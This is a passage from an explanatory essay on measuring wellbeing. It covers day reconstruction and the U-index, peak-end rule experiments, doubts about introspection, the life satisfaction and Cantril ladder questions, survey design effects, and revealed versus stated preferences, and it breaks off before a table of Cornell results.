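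1. They answer general questions about themselves, including how satisfied they are with their life as a whole.
2. They divide the previous day into episodes, like scenes in a film. They name each one and note when it began and ended. Most episodes last between 15 minutes and 2 hours.
3. They open a second envelope. For each episode they write down what they were doing, where they were and who they were with. They also rate 12 feelings, such as happy, worried, frustrated and tired, from 0 (not at all) to 6 (very much).

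The researcher then weights each episode's ratings by its length. Respondents open the second envelope only after completing the diary, because people who knew the questions in advance might choose their episodes to suit them. Respondents keep the diary and hand in only the ratings, so they can write things they would not want anyone else to read. The procedure takes 45 to 75 minutes.

An invented day shows what researchers can do with the answers:

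| Episode | Hours | Happy | Strongest unpleasant feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commuting | 1 | 1 | Frustrated, 4 |
| Working | 8 | 2 | Worried, 3 |
| Walking | 1 | 4 | Worried, 1 |
| Dinner with friends | 2 | 5 | Annoyed, 1 |

The four happiness ratings average 3, but weighted by time they average only 2.6, because work fills most of the day. Another summary is the U-index, which USC Dornsife's *Subjective Well-Being* describes as the percentage of time in which a person's most intense emotion is a negative one. Here it is 9 hours out of 12, or 75%.

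The U-index makes it easier to compare people, since it depends only on which of a person's own feelings was strongest. Someone who gives high numbers to everything gets the same result as someone who gives low numbers to everything. But the index ignores intensity, and a small change in ratings can change it a lot. If this person had rated work at 3 for happy and 2 for worried, their U-index would have been 8%.

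*A survey method for characterizing daily life experience*, which the inventors of the method published in *Science*, reports the first large application. That 2004 paper covers 909 employed women, all from Texas and recruited as a convenience sample, meaning that they were people the researchers could easily reach rather than a random selection. The Washington Times (2004) printed some of the average scores for positive feeling, on the scale from 0 to 6:

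| Activity | Average score |
|---|---|
| Intimate relations | 5.10 |
| Socialising | 4.59 |
| Relaxing | 4.42 |
| Looking after their children | 3.86 |
| Housework | 3.73 |
| Paid work | 3.62 |
| Commuting | 3.45 |

Looking after children also scored below exercising, watching television and preparing food. Norbert Schwarz, one of the method's inventors, explains in Innovations Report's *New method measures emotional quality of daily experience* that it sounds terrible to say you don't generally enjoy time with your children, but anyone can admit that they were a pain last night. If this is right, general questions partly pick up what people think they ought to feel. The scores don't show that children make parents worse off, because they compare activities, not parents with childless people. They also don't show how someone would feel if they swapped an hour of child care for an hour of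 television.

The women's answers closely matched earlier findings from experience sampling. In *A Population Approach to the Study of Emotion*, Stone, Schwartz and colleagues looked at how 12 emotions rose and fell over the working day in the same sample, and reproduced several patterns from earlier studies. This is good evidence that the method works for groups, but weaker evidence that it works for individuals. A woman who had forgotten how Tuesday morning felt could have filled the gap with her general idea of how mornings feel, and the averages would still have been about right.

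### Affect questions in official surveys

Few national surveys can take an hour per person, so statistical offices have mostly asked short questions about the previous day. In 2013 the OECD put three of these, on how happy, worried and depressed people had felt, in its core module, the handful of questions it most wants every country to ask. In 2025 it moved questions about the previous day's feelings to an optional module, though it still considers them valid and advises countries that already ask them to continue.

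One reason was sample size, since any one person's yesterday may have been unusual and only a large sample evens this out. The other was brevity, since covering all of affect takes more than one question. The core module now has just one affect question, which asks about pain over the past week, from 0 for no pain to 10 for the worst imaginable. The OECD generally wants affect questions to cover as short a period as possible, but it chose a week so that smaller surveys could use the question too. It presents pain as one useful example of an affective state, not as a summary of how people feel, so a country that asks only the core questions will learn very little about its people's moods.

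The OECD recommends that statistical offices with room for a few more survey questions ask about four feelings: happy, calm, worried and sad. Two are pleasant and two unpleasant, and each pair has one excited and one quiet feeling. Calm is new to the short list. The OECD added it partly because answers about calm differ more from answers about life satisfaction than answers about happiness do. Subtracting the average of the unpleasant ratings from the average of the pleasant ones gives an affect balance. Someone who answers 6, 7, 5 and 2 has a balance of 6.5 − 3.5, or +3.

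Time-use surveys, in which people already keep a diary of their day, come closest to the theory. Italian and French statisticians have asked people to rate every activity from −3 (very unpleasant) to +3 (very pleasant). Unlike a 0 to 6 rating of "happy", this scale has a neutral midpoint. The Italian office is satisfied with its scale and plans to use it again in 2033, while the French office is switching to general questions about satisfaction with time use. The American Time Use Survey picks three activities at random from each diary and asks about several feelings during each. The OECD recommends rating every activity in the diary to get an accurate figure for each person's day, and sampling three activities when researchers need to measure feelings such as pain and tiredness separately.

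### Why memory is a poor substitute

Researchers need to measure feelings moment by moment because people's judgement of an experience after the event, called remembered utility, often differs from the sum of the moments.

*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) describes an early demonstration in which participants saw discomfort ratings that another person had supposedly given every five minutes during something unpleasant, such as loud drilling. One series was 2, 5, 8 and another was 2, 5, 8, 4. The second episode added five minutes of discomfort to the first, raising the total from 15 to 19, yet participants judged it much less unpleasant.

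The peak-end rule predicts this. Under the rule, people judge an episode by roughly the average of its most intense moment and its last one. An episode rated 2, 5, 8 has a peak and an end of 8, which average 8, while one rated 2, 5, 8, 4 has a peak of 8 and an end of 4, which average 6. The second episode therefore seems milder, although it is worse. A combination of peak and end accounted for 94% of the variation in participants' judgements, and adding duration explained only another 3%. Psychologists call this disregard for an episode's length "duration neglect".

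The same thing happened when people judged their own experiences. In a study that Kahneman and colleagues summarise in the 1997 paper, participants watched 16 short film clips, some pleasant (a coral reef) and some horrible (an amputation), in versions of about 45 or 120 seconds, and moved a knob throughout to show how they felt. The average of the peak and final knob readings correlated with their later ratings at 0.77 for the pleasant films and 0.69 for the horrible ones. Once the researchers allowed for peak and end, duration correlated with the later ratings at 0.06 and −0.02.

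#### The cold-water experiment

The 1993 paper's main experiment tested whether people would act on such memories. Thirty-two male students at the University of California went through two trials in random order, using a different hand for each. In the short trial, they kept a hand in painfully cold 14°C water for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for another 30 seconds while the experimenter secretly warmed the water to about 15°C, which still hurt, but less. They then chose which trial to repeat.

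Twenty-two of the 32 people chose the long trial, including 17 of the 21 whose discomfort had clearly dropped at the end. The other 11, who had felt little or no relief, split 5 to 6, as the peak-end rule would suggest. In a repeat of the experiment without real-time pain reports, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial. These samples are small, but the result doesn't depend on cold water. Two of the same researchers, Charles Schreiber and Kahneman, later found that people preferred ten seconds of loud, unpleasant noise followed by four quieter seconds to the ten loud seconds alone.

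Most of the students could say correctly which trial had lasted longer, but they didn't use that knowledge when choosing. One muttered, when he compared the two trials, that his choice didn't seem to make much sense.

#### The colonoscopy trial

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a flexible tube. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, randomly assigned 682 patients to the usual procedure or to a version in which the doctor left the tip of the tube resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. The doctors opened the sealed envelope containing the assignment only at the final stage, so it couldn't influence how they did the earlier stages, and the patients never learned which version they had. Patients rated their pain every minute from 0 to 10, and gave an overall judgement once the drugs had worn off.

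| | Usual procedure | Extended procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in minutes | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Pain in the final three minutes | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Total discomfort as remembered, 0 to 10 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Rank among eight unpleasant experiences (8 is worst) | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The milder ending improved patients' memory of the procedure, but by only half a point. The evidence that it changed their behaviour is much weaker. The difference in return rates, 48% versus 53%, could easily be chance, and it became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for the patient's history, the reason for the procedure and what the doctor found. The adjusted odds of returning were 41% higher with the extended procedure, with a confidence interval from 2% to 96%.

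In the same trial, patients' remembered pain correlated more strongly with their average pain (0.56) than with their peak pain (0.44) or their pain in the last three minutes (0.33), which fits the peak-end rule less well. Remembered pain correlated only weakly with duration (0.10).

#### Later tests

Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) reviewed the whole literature in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* and found the same combination. Across 174 pooled results, peak and end together correlated strongly with later judgements, at 0.58, but the plain average of all the moments did about as well. Duration had essentially no effect.

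The effect of peaks and ends is less tidy in daily life than in the laboratory. Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, used more than 131,000 momentary reports from 1,889 people, collected by experience sampling. The peaks and end of a period did have a disproportionate influence on how people later judged it, but the effect depended on how the researchers worded the question and on whether they counted a single moment, a day or a week as the peak.

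At the end of a single day, people remember fairly well how they felt during it. *How was your day?* (2020) finds that evening ratings agree quite closely with the average of ratings made during the same day. People remembered their unpleasant feelings as more intense than they had reported at the time, though this difference was smaller among older people, and they gave slightly more weight to the worst and the most recent moments.

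So people mainly forget how long an experience lasted. Their memories seem to preserve roughly how intense it was, which is enough to compare one day with another, because all days are about equally long, but not to compare a treatment that hurts for a week with one that hurts just as much for a month. As a simple fix, the 1997 paper suggests asking people separately how long something lasted and how it felt on average, and having the researcher multiply the two.

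### The experience or the memory

Evidence that memory and experience differ doesn't settle which of them a measure should count. Kahneman (1999) argued in *Objective happiness* that it should count experience. On this view, a person's happiness over a period is the average of their instant utility during it, whatever they say afterwards.

The cold-water experiment supports this view, because the students' choice looks like a mistake by their own standards. When researchers described a long and a short trial side by side, almost everyone picked the short one. In the 1993 paper, the researchers also doubted that any student offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have asked to keep his hand in the water. A measure based on the students' memories would count the extra 30 seconds of pain as an improvement.

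Memories last much longer than most experiences. Kahneman liked to tell of a man who had been enjoying a recording of a symphony until a dreadful screech near the end, and who complained that it had ruined the whole experience. Kahneman answered that it had ruined only the memory, since the man had already had the pleasure of the music. That seems right but incomplete, because remembering is an experience too. If the man winces whenever he thinks of that symphony, his discomfort belongs in the sum of his feelings. So does the pleasure of showing friends the photographs after a holiday. A hedonist can therefore give memories weight without letting them override how the experience felt at the time.

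Perrett (1999), in *Preferring more pain to less*, asks whether doctors should extend a colonoscopy with a spell of milder pain so that patients remember it less badly, and argues that the experiments create no serious ethical dilemma. If the better memory brings a patient back and the doctor catches a cancer early, the extra minute was worth it on almost any theory of wellbeing. But it was worth it as a means to that result, which doesn't imply that the patient suffered less. Doctors in the trial did this without telling patients, and whether that is permissible is a question about consent that can't be settled with either measure.

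Remembered evaluations are more defensible when people are judging more than their feelings. A climber who was cold and frightened for most of an ascent may call it the best week of her life. She may be neglecting how long she was miserable, or she may know and think that reaching the summit was worth it. Researchers could test this by showing her the ratings she gave during the climb. If she changes her mind, her memory had misled her. If she doesn't, she is applying a standard other than pleasure, and the disagreement is about what to measure rather than how accurate her memory is. Kahneman later came to think that people care more about being satisfied with their lives than about having pleasant moments.

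### Whether people know how they feel now

Even experience sampling relies on people knowing how they feel when prompted, and some philosophers doubt that they do. In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008), Eric Schwitzgebel describes his wife remarking that he seems angry about doing the dishes. He examines himself honestly, finds no anger and says so. He thinks he is usually wrong in such cases, because his wife can tell more about his mood from his face than he can by introspection.

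Daniel Haybron worries more about feelings that people have stopped noticing. One example in his paper *Do We Know How Happy We Are?* (2007) is a refrigerator with a loud whine. After a while you no longer hear it. Then the motor cuts out, and you notice a wonderful silence and a headache. If you had been prompted to report your feelings while the motor was running, you would have said you felt fine, even if the noise was spoiling your afternoon. Haybron thinks that low-level anxiety and stress can escape people's attention in the same way.

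There is a good deal of evidence that reports of present feelings are informative. In an earlier colonoscopy study, summarised in the 1997 paper, an observer estimated the discomfort of 53 patients every minute, while the patients gave no ratings during the procedure. The peak-end average of the observer's estimates correlated at 0.71 with the patients' judgements afterwards. Doctors' ratings of their patients' overall discomfort correlated at 0.67 with the patients' ratings.

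Reports also follow physical changes that people don't know about. When the experimenter in the cold-water study warmed the water by about one degree, average discomfort fell by 2.65 points on a scale from 0 to 14. Kahneman and colleagues point out that loudness and warmth are as private as pleasure, yet researchers have measured both for decades, because reported intensity rises with the physical stimulus in much the same way from person to person. Ratings of the pleasantness of sugar solutions and the pain of electric shocks follow a similar pattern. Precise measurements of facial expression also agree, though imperfectly, with what people say.

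Redelmeier and colleagues found that 45% of the patients who ranked their colonoscopy as the worst of the eight experiences came back for another, compared with 64% of those who ranked it as the least bad. The OECD also cites research in which positive affect and other reports of subjective wellbeing predict people's health, work and voting over longer periods. This evidence is weaker, because a report that missed half of what someone felt could still predict their health.

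Most of this evidence concerns pain and other feelings that are hard to overlook, so it is a better reply to general scepticism about introspection than to Haybron. An observer can see a patient flinch, but has far fewer signs by which to recognise that someone is slightly tense all day. Correlations also can't reveal an error that everyone makes. If all the patients had overlooked the same background worry, their ratings would have agreed with the doctors' just as well.

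An error that everyone makes may be harmless when researchers compare groups, but this kind of error could easily differ between groups. Suppose people living beside a motorway stop noticing the traffic after a year, although it still makes their evenings slightly worse. They would rate their evenings about as highly as people on a quiet street do, and a researcher would conclude that the noise does them no harm. Measuring stress hormones might reveal a difference between the two streets, but it would not show whether the people by the motorway feel worse than they say or are under a physical strain they don't feel.

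## Asking people to judge their lives as a whole

A life evaluation takes one question and a few seconds because people sum up their lives themselves, while reconstructing a single day can take more than an hour.

The standard life satisfaction question is "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril's Ladder* (Padgett, Felton and colleagues, 2026) gives this wording, with answers from 0 (not at all satisfied) to 10 (completely satisfied). For Cantril's ladder, people imagine a ladder with steps numbered from zero to ten, where the top is the best possible life for them and the bottom is the worst. They then choose the step on which they feel they stand now. Gallup asks the ladder question every year in more than 140 countries, and the annual World Happiness Report ranks countries by the average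 answer.

Neither question tells people what to consider. Before Ruth, the bookseller, can answer 9, she has to do roughly five things:

1. She recalls facts and feelings about her life, such as the shop's takings, her friends and her bad knee.
2. She selects a few of them, since she can't review 61 years.
3. She weighs them against each other.
4. She compares the result with a standard, which could be her sister's life, her own life ten years ago or the life she once hoped for.
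5. She chooses a number.

*The temperature effect on perceived income* describes the classical model of how people answer survey questions, which has four steps: understanding, retrieving, judging and selecting a response. Ruth's answer could change at any step even if her life stayed the same. For example, if her sister buys a house in France, Ruth's standard may rise and her score may fall. In the model R = r(h) + e, only the choice of a number belongs to the reporting function r. The earlier steps produce the judgement h, so disturbing them can change what Ruth thinks of her life at that moment, not only how she reports it.

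### What people have in mind

The most direct way to find out what people consider when they answer a wellbeing question is to ask them straight afterwards. Benjamin, Debnam Guzman and colleagues (2021) did this with 3,040 American adults online in *What Do Happiness Data Mean?*. Each person answered one of eight wellbeing questions, chosen at random. Three were close to the standard questions on life satisfaction, the ladder and happiness, and the other five were new. People then moved sliders, scored from 0 to 100, to show how much various things had counted in their answer.

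People took a median of 12.6 seconds to answer, and differences in response time between questions depended almost entirely on how many words they had to read. Such quick answers could mean that people used a shortcut, such as checking their current mood, or that they already had a rough idea of how their lives were going, as most people do of whether they like their job.

In most of the eight questions, including the three standard ones, people gave more weight to the present than to their life as a whole. In the standard questions they gave the most weight to "right this moment" and "today", but they also considered the past and the future, and every time frame averaged around 50 or more out of 100. This makes some results hard to interpret. Suppose a medical student is miserable in her final year but expects to love being a doctor. She might answer 4 if she judges her life at present and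 8 if she includes her future career. Depending on which time frame students use, a researcher could conclude that medical training is bad for people or that it is good for them.

Depending on the question, between 75% and 90% of people also gave at least some weight to a group larger than themselves. Those who did gave themselves the most weight, always above 70, and their immediate family the second most, above 60 for nearly every question. The ladder produced slightly more self-centred answers than the other two standard questions. A father whose daughter is ill may report a 5 because her illness makes him miserable, in which case his answer reflects his own wellbeing. Or he may be fairly content himself but report a 5 because he took the question to be about his family. An average of everyone's answers would then count his daughter's illness twice, once in her score and once in his.

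The parts of life that counted most were income and financial security, family life and physical health, in that order. Benjamin and colleagues have only preliminary results on what people judge their lives against. For the three standard questions, people reported relying most on their usual emotions. Comparisons with their goals and with their own past counted almost as much, while an absolute standard generally counted least.

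People may not know how they reached their ratings and may be inventing sensible reasons for a number that came from somewhere else, but some evidence suggests they aren't only doing that. For twelve parts of life, the weights correlated at 0.77 with estimates from an earlier survey in which people chose between hypothetical options. The weights also changed with small changes in wording. People rating their "overall personal well-being" gave themselves a weight of 80 and their family 60, while those rating the wellbeing of "you and your family" gave 73 and 72. The order of the weights is more trustworthy than their size, because careless answers pull every average towards the middle of the slider. Someone who never thought about the future may also have moved its slider slightly just because it appeared on the screen.

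### The ladder and thoughts of wealth

A ladder is a common image of social rank, so it might lead people to think about status. Nilsson, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2024), in *The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth*, tested this on 1,581 British adults. Each person answered the ladder question or one of four altered versions, then wrote five short descriptions of what each end of the scale meant to them. The researchers counted how many of the words describing the top end appeared in standard dictionaries of power and money words.

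| Version of the question | Words about power or money |
|---|---|
| The original ladder | 17% |
| No ladder, but still a "bottom" and "top" | about 11% |
| No ladder, "bottom" or "top" | about 7% |
| "The most harmonious life" instead of the best possible life | about 5% |

People who saw no ladder still mentioned money, but more often as security and comfort than as being rich. Their scores were also less closely correlated with their sense of their own place in society (0.43 without the ladder, 0.54 with it).

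The counts are rough because the power dictionary includes ordinary words such as "own" and "order", but two other language analyses gave similar results. The comparison between the first two rows is the most reliable because the researchers assigned those versions at random on the same evening, whereas they recruited people for the other versions a month later. Even with the original ladder, more than four fifths of the words were unrelated to power or money. The study also shows only what British people think the top of the ladder is like, not how they decide where they stand on it.

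The researchers also asked people which level they would like to be on. The top is defined as the best possible life for that person, so everyone should want a 10. Fewer than a third did, and the average was 8.4, compared with 8.9 when there was no ladder. Many people apparently took "the best possible life" to mean something other than the life that would be best for them. If they were picturing a life of great wealth, which they didn't want, someone who rates their current life a 7 may be less than three levels below the life they want. Nilsson and colleagues could not explain why most people didn't choose a 10 in any version of the question, including those about happiness and harmony.

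Padgett and colleagues compared the ladder with the life satisfaction question in 22 countries, using answers from about 197,000 people. They correlated each question with eleven other ratings of happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and finances. Life satisfaction had the higher average correlation in every country. The difference was clear for relationships (0.46 for life satisfaction, 0.36 for the ladder) but almost nil for finances (0.34 and 0.33), where the researchers had expected the ladder to have the higher correlation.

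This is a reason to prefer the life satisfaction question, though the test may have favoured it. Life satisfaction was in the same set of questions as the other eleven ratings, and people often answer similar questions in similar ways. Interviewers also reminded people of the ladder several times during that set, so the study can't isolate the effect of the ladder image.

### Whether people make up their answers on the spot

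Kahneman, who made a case for measuring feelings from moment to moment, argued in 1999 that judgements of life satisfaction are unreliable and biased, according to *Subjective Indicators of Well-Being* (2025), a post on Replication Index, a blog about psychological research. The suspicion was that most people have no settled opinion of their lives, and that when an interviewer asks for one, they form it from whatever is on their minds.

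The most famous evidence comes from a study that the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore published in 1983, in which interviewers telephoned people on sunny and rainy days. People rated their lives well over a point higher on a ten-point scale on sunny days. When the interviewer first drew attention to the weather, the difference largely disappeared. Schwarz and Clore proposed that people use their mood as a clue to how their lives are going, but discount a bad mood once they notice that the rain caused it.

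Other experiments seemed to support this. *Weather Matters; Climate Doesn’t* cites studies in which people reported higher wellbeing after finding a dime on a photocopier or receiving a bar of chocolate. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* describes another experiment, in which people sitting in a pleasant room rated their lives higher, but their own housing lower, than people in an unpleasant room did. Apparently the pleasant room improved their mood, which they took as information about their lives, and also raised the standard by which they judged their housing.

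The weather study had only 14 people in each group. With groups that small, two averages have to differ by about three quarters of a standard deviation for the difference to be statistically significant. If sunshine had a small effect, any statistically significant estimate from a study this size would greatly overstate it.

Thirty years later, the psychologists Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless compared the answers of more than a million Americans, collected over five years, with the weather on the day of each interview. Most weather conditions had no relationship with life satisfaction, and the few effects they found were so small that only an enormous sample could have revealed them. With half a million people in each of two groups, even a difference of one hundredth of a standard deviation would be detectable. Some other large studies have found an effect. *How weather conditions affect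 well-being* cites higher life satisfaction on sunny days in Germany, and Dolan (2025), in *Can sunshine make you happier?*, reports slightly higher scores on sunnier days in China. So the weather may have some influence, but a much smaller one than the original study found.

#### Earlier questions

The evidence that question order matters is stronger. In 1988 Fritz Strack, Leonard Martin and Schwarz asked students how happy they were and how often they went on dates. The answers were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first, but their correlation was 0.66 when the dating question came first. This effect is also unusually large. Ulrich Schimmack and Shigehiro Oishi pooled studies of question order in 2005 and found a small average effect.

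Earlier questions in a survey can badly distort a national statistic on how people rate their lives. The economist Angus Deaton found this in Gallup's daily survey of about 1,000 Americans. In early 2009 Gallup asked a random half of them political questions first, including whether they were satisfied with the way things were going in the country. Those people rated their lives about 0.6 of a step lower on the ladder. This difference was far larger than the drop during the worst of the financial crisis, which Deaton was trying to measure. Most of the effect went away when Gallup asked fewer political questions and followed them with one about people's personal lives.

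A question about politics can matter much more than a rainy afternoon. It comes seconds before the ladder question and prompts a gloomy judgement about how things are going, which people can easily carry over to their own lives. It also pushes everyone's answers the same way, whereas the effects of rain would mostly average out over a year of interviews.

#### The focusing illusion

A question about dating or politics draws attention to one part of life, and people tend to give too much weight to whatever they are thinking about. Psychologists call this the focusing illusion. David Schkade and Kahneman demonstrated it in 1998 with nearly 2,000 students in California and the Midwest. Some rated their own lives, and others guessed how a student like themselves would rate life in one of the two regions. The Californians and Midwesterners were about equally satisfied with their lives, but students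 in both regions expected Californians to be more satisfied.

People comparing California with Ohio think first of the climate, but Californians spend most of the day thinking about other things. When researchers asked them about their lives in general, the climate hardly affected their answers.

This result is mainly evidence against people's predictions of life evaluations, though it is often taken as a reason to distrust the evaluations themselves. The students who rated their own lives did not make the mistake. The illusion does affect ratings when something in the survey draws people's attention to one part of their lives. A question about dating does this, and the image of a ladder may draw attention to status.

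#### Stability and prediction

People's answers are more stable than they would be if they made them up from passing thoughts. *Weather Matters; Climate Doesn’t* reports that people's first and second answers in Krueger and Schkade's repeated survey correlated at between 0.6 and 0.7. Single answers are still noisy. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points across people, a correlation of 0.65 implies that a single answer is typically off by about 1.2 points, counting any real change between the interviews as error. An error of that size is a serious problem for a doctor assessing one patient, but not for a statistical office averaging 5,000 answers.

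The scores also predict things that passing thoughts could not. *Association of environmental and sociodemographic factors with life satisfaction* cites research in which low life satisfaction predicted depression and anxiety, and mentions links with illness and death. In *Why single-item measures of wellbeing are best*, Helliwell, Layard and colleagues cite studies in which life satisfaction predicted the pattern of international migration, and predicted election results better than economic measures did.

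In 2002, Schimmack, Ed Diener and Oishi suggested that this stability arises because people tend to think of the same things each time they are asked. A woman whose marriage and health matter most to her will probably think of them in both March and June. So the charge is half right. People probably do put their answers together when asked, but they mostly draw on the same considerations, so their answers stay stable unless the survey itself brings something new to mind.

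### One question or several

Even a stable answer to one question might leave out much of what matters. In 2025 Tyler VanderWeele and Byron Johnson argued in *Nature Human Behaviour* that wellbeing has several dimensions and that researchers should measure them separately. Their own project, the Global Flourishing Study, follows more than 200,000 people in 22 countries and one territory and asks them every year about dozens of aspects of their lives, usually with one question for each. Earlier surveys either covered as many countries but interviewed different people each time, or followed the same people in only one or a few countries.

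The study also has an index that combines twelve of its questions, covering happiness and life satisfaction, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. Indonesia, Mexico and the Philippines score highest on it, whereas the Nordic countries rank highest in the World Happiness Report, which uses the ladder.

Helliwell and colleagues, who edit the World Happiness Report, replied in the same journal in February 2026. Their best argument is that such an index mixes wellbeing with its causes. Suppose an index is the average of people's ratings of their life satisfaction, their health and their finances. If shorter hospital waiting lists raise the average health rating by one point and the other two ratings stay the same, the index rises by a third of a point, even though people are no more satisfied with their lives. Researchers also can't use the index to find out how much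 health matters to wellbeing, because its designers have already decided that health counts for a third. If the outcome is a single life evaluation, researchers can estimate from the data how much health, income and friendship each contribute. The editors add that when Indonesia outranks Sweden on such an index, this reflects the weights its designers chose rather than how Indonesians and Swedes judge their own lives.

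The Global Flourishing Study researchers replied in August 2026. Their paper, *The design and analysis architecture of the Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), responded to a different critic, the economist David Blanchflower, but also addressed the editors' position. They point out that different aspects of wellbeing follow different patterns. People in richer countries rate their lives more highly but report less meaning in life. Adults who were abused or neglected as children do worse on most measures, yet they volunteer more and give more to charity. Life evaluations alone would not show these differences. VanderWeele and colleagues accept that some policy decisions may need a single question, so the two sides are closer than the titles of their articles suggest.

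Neither argument settles what wellbeing is. An objective-list theory counts good relationships as part of wellbeing rather than a cause of it, and the editors assume without argument that such a theory is wrong. The different patterns don't show that it is right. Volunteering could have its own pattern because it isn't part of the volunteer's wellbeing at all. But the patterns do show that a government could raise life evaluations while people's sense of meaning declined, and it would want to know if that happened. It could find out by publishing the separate results side by side, without combining them into an index. The editors' argument gives no reason not to do this. They too want surveys to ask about health, freedom and relationships, but they object to adding the answers up.

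Some psychologists think that both sides ask too few questions. In *Disagreement about recommendations for measurement of well-being*, Ryff, Boylan and Kirsch rejected a 2020 proposal by VanderWeele and others that surveys short of space should include at least one wellbeing question. They consider one question inadequate, and they also object to short scales with only one question for each aspect of wellbeing. Their example is Japan, where pleasant feelings often don't predict better health as they do in the United States, but a sense of purpose seems to matter in both countries. This is a good reason to include more questions in a health study. It is a less convincing reason to leave a single question out of a labour force survey that has no room for more, since the alternative is to learn nothing about wellbeing.

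#### The effect of income

The two sides also disagree about whether the ladder gives too much weight to money. Helliwell and colleagues say that income has a similar effect on the ladder and on life satisfaction when Gallup asks both questions. Padgett and colleagues cite several studies that found income was more strongly linked to the ladder. They also quote an earlier passage in which Helliwell and others speculated that the ladder might encourage people to think more materialistically. Padgett and colleagues expect that replacing the ladder with life satisfaction would change the World Happiness Report's ranking considerably, with countries such as Indonesia and the Philippines moving up.

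A strong link with income doesn't make a measure faulty. Replication Index's *How to Measure Happinesses* points out that money buys food, shelter and medicine, so people in rich countries may score higher because their lives are better. A measure with no link to income would also need defending. Nilsson's study is more worrying than the correlation because it shows that the form of the question changes what people think about.

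Part of the disagreement between the rankings may come from how people were surveyed rather than from definitions. *An Evaluation of Biases in Wellbeing Estimates* (Blanchflower, Bryson and Cui, 2025) found that people in the Global Flourishing Study generally reported higher wellbeing to a telephone interviewer than online. Fifteen countries used both methods, while seven of the most advanced used only the web, which could make rich countries look worse than they are. VanderWeele and colleagues agree that the method probably affects the results, but people were not randomly assigned to a method, and in countries that used both, older people were much more likely to answer by telephone. The size of the bias is therefore unknown. It matters less when researchers follow the same people over time, since each person normally keeps to the same method.

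### Choosing how to ask

For a general survey with room for only one life evaluation, the life satisfaction question seems better than the ladder. It is shorter, it doesn't use an image of rank, and most rich countries already use it, as the OECD recommends. An office that has used the ladder for twenty years has a good reason to continue, because a new question would break the series. It could ask both for a few years so that users can see how much the answers differ.

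Researchers with a narrower purpose can adjust the wording. Benjamin and colleagues found that the question "How would you rate your overall personal well-being?" came closest to getting people to judge their own lives at present, although they still gave their families considerable weight. Someone evaluating a programme for carers might ask about the carer and the family separately, so that relief for one doesn't hide strain on the other. Stating the period, such as the past year, also helps.

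Placement is the easiest thing to get right. The life evaluation question should come near the start of the survey, before questions about politics, money or health direct people's attention. Where that is impossible, Gallup's experience suggests putting a question about personal life between those topics and the life evaluation. Keeping the same order every year matters even more. If political questions always come first, the trend may still be accurate, but if the survey first adds them in 2027, people will seem to have become less satisfied that year.

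The same goes for the choice between telephone, web and face-to-face interviews. An office that has to change should run the old and new methods together for a while and assign people to them at random, which the Global Flourishing Study did not do. Otherwise it can't tell whether a difference in results comes from the interview method or from who responds. The choice can also affect conclusions about which groups are doing badly. *Wellbeing, Youth and Survey Mode* (Blanchflower and Bryson, 2026) found that the high rates of distress among young people in web surveys were far less apparent in telephone surveys.

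Finally, the number of answer options matters. With three, as in the General Social Survey's happiness question, someone whose life improves a little will usually give the same answer as before. A scale from 0 to 10 picks up smaller changes, and people find it easy to use. In Benjamin and colleagues' survey, the median difficulty rating for the questions was 11 out of 100. But many answers on the longer scale are still near the top. The median answer to the life satisfaction question was 8, and anyone who already answers 10 cannot report an improvement. The ladder question has less of this problem, with a median of 6 and the fewest 10s of all eight questions, although this may be partly because people imagine something grander at the top.

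## Measuring what people prefer

If a life goes better the more a person gets of what they prefer, measuring wellbeing requires finding out what people prefer and how strongly. Researchers can infer preferences from what people choose, which economists call revealed preference. They can also describe some options and ask people which they would choose, which gives a stated preference. People have a reason to take real choices seriously because those choices have consequences, but stated choices can cover things that nobody buys or sells, such as a healthy family or freedom from loneliness.

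### What observed choices leave open

Suppose Anna always takes tea over coffee, and coffee over water. An economist can record this by giving tea a utility of 3, coffee 2 and water 1. The numbers 300, 20 and 1 would work just as well, because they put the drinks in the same order and predict the same choices. So the choices don't show whether Anna prefers tea slightly or strongly.

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that a person's consistent choices between gambles determine the relative sizes of the gaps between the utilities of her options. Suppose Anna can have either coffee for sure or a lottery ticket that gives her tea or water. If she is indifferent when the chance of tea is 60%, a researcher who sets the utility of water at 0 and tea at 1 should put coffee at 0.6. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, because if a set of utilities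 u fits Anna's choices, so does au + b, for any positive a and any b.

This is why we can't compare people from their choices alone. Suppose Ben makes the same choices as Anna, so his utilities are also 1, 0.6 and 0. He may still hardly care what he drinks, while going without tea ruins Anna's morning. An economist would need to know a for each of them to say who gains more from a cup of tea, and b as well to say who is better off, but their choices reveal neither.

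The amount people will pay is an unreliable way to compare the strength of their preferences, because a pound matters less to someone who has many. If a banker will pay £200 for an opera ticket and a nurse will pay £20, the banker may simply be richer. An economist can give the nurse's pounds more weight, but needs evidence or value judgements from outside the two purchases to decide how much more.

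People also choose from the options they can afford and know about. A family living beside a motorway may not mind the noise, or may have found no other flat at that rent. The man with amnesia who used both of his toasters could choose freely between them every morning, but he didn't know that one would give him a shock.

### Choosing the less happy option

Researchers could use happiness questions to measure preferences if people always chose what they expected to make them happiest. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, tested this with 2,699 people: patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, a representative telephone sample of Americans and students at Cornell University. In one scenario, people compared a job paying $80,000 that allowed 7.5 hours of sleep a night with a job paying $140,000 that allowed 6. Most people said which job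 would give them a happier life and also which one they thought they would choose.

The two answers agreed 83% of the time on average. In about one case in six, then, people would not choose what they expected to make them happiest. The share varied a lot with the decision, as these results from Cornell show (they leave out students who expected no difference in happiness):

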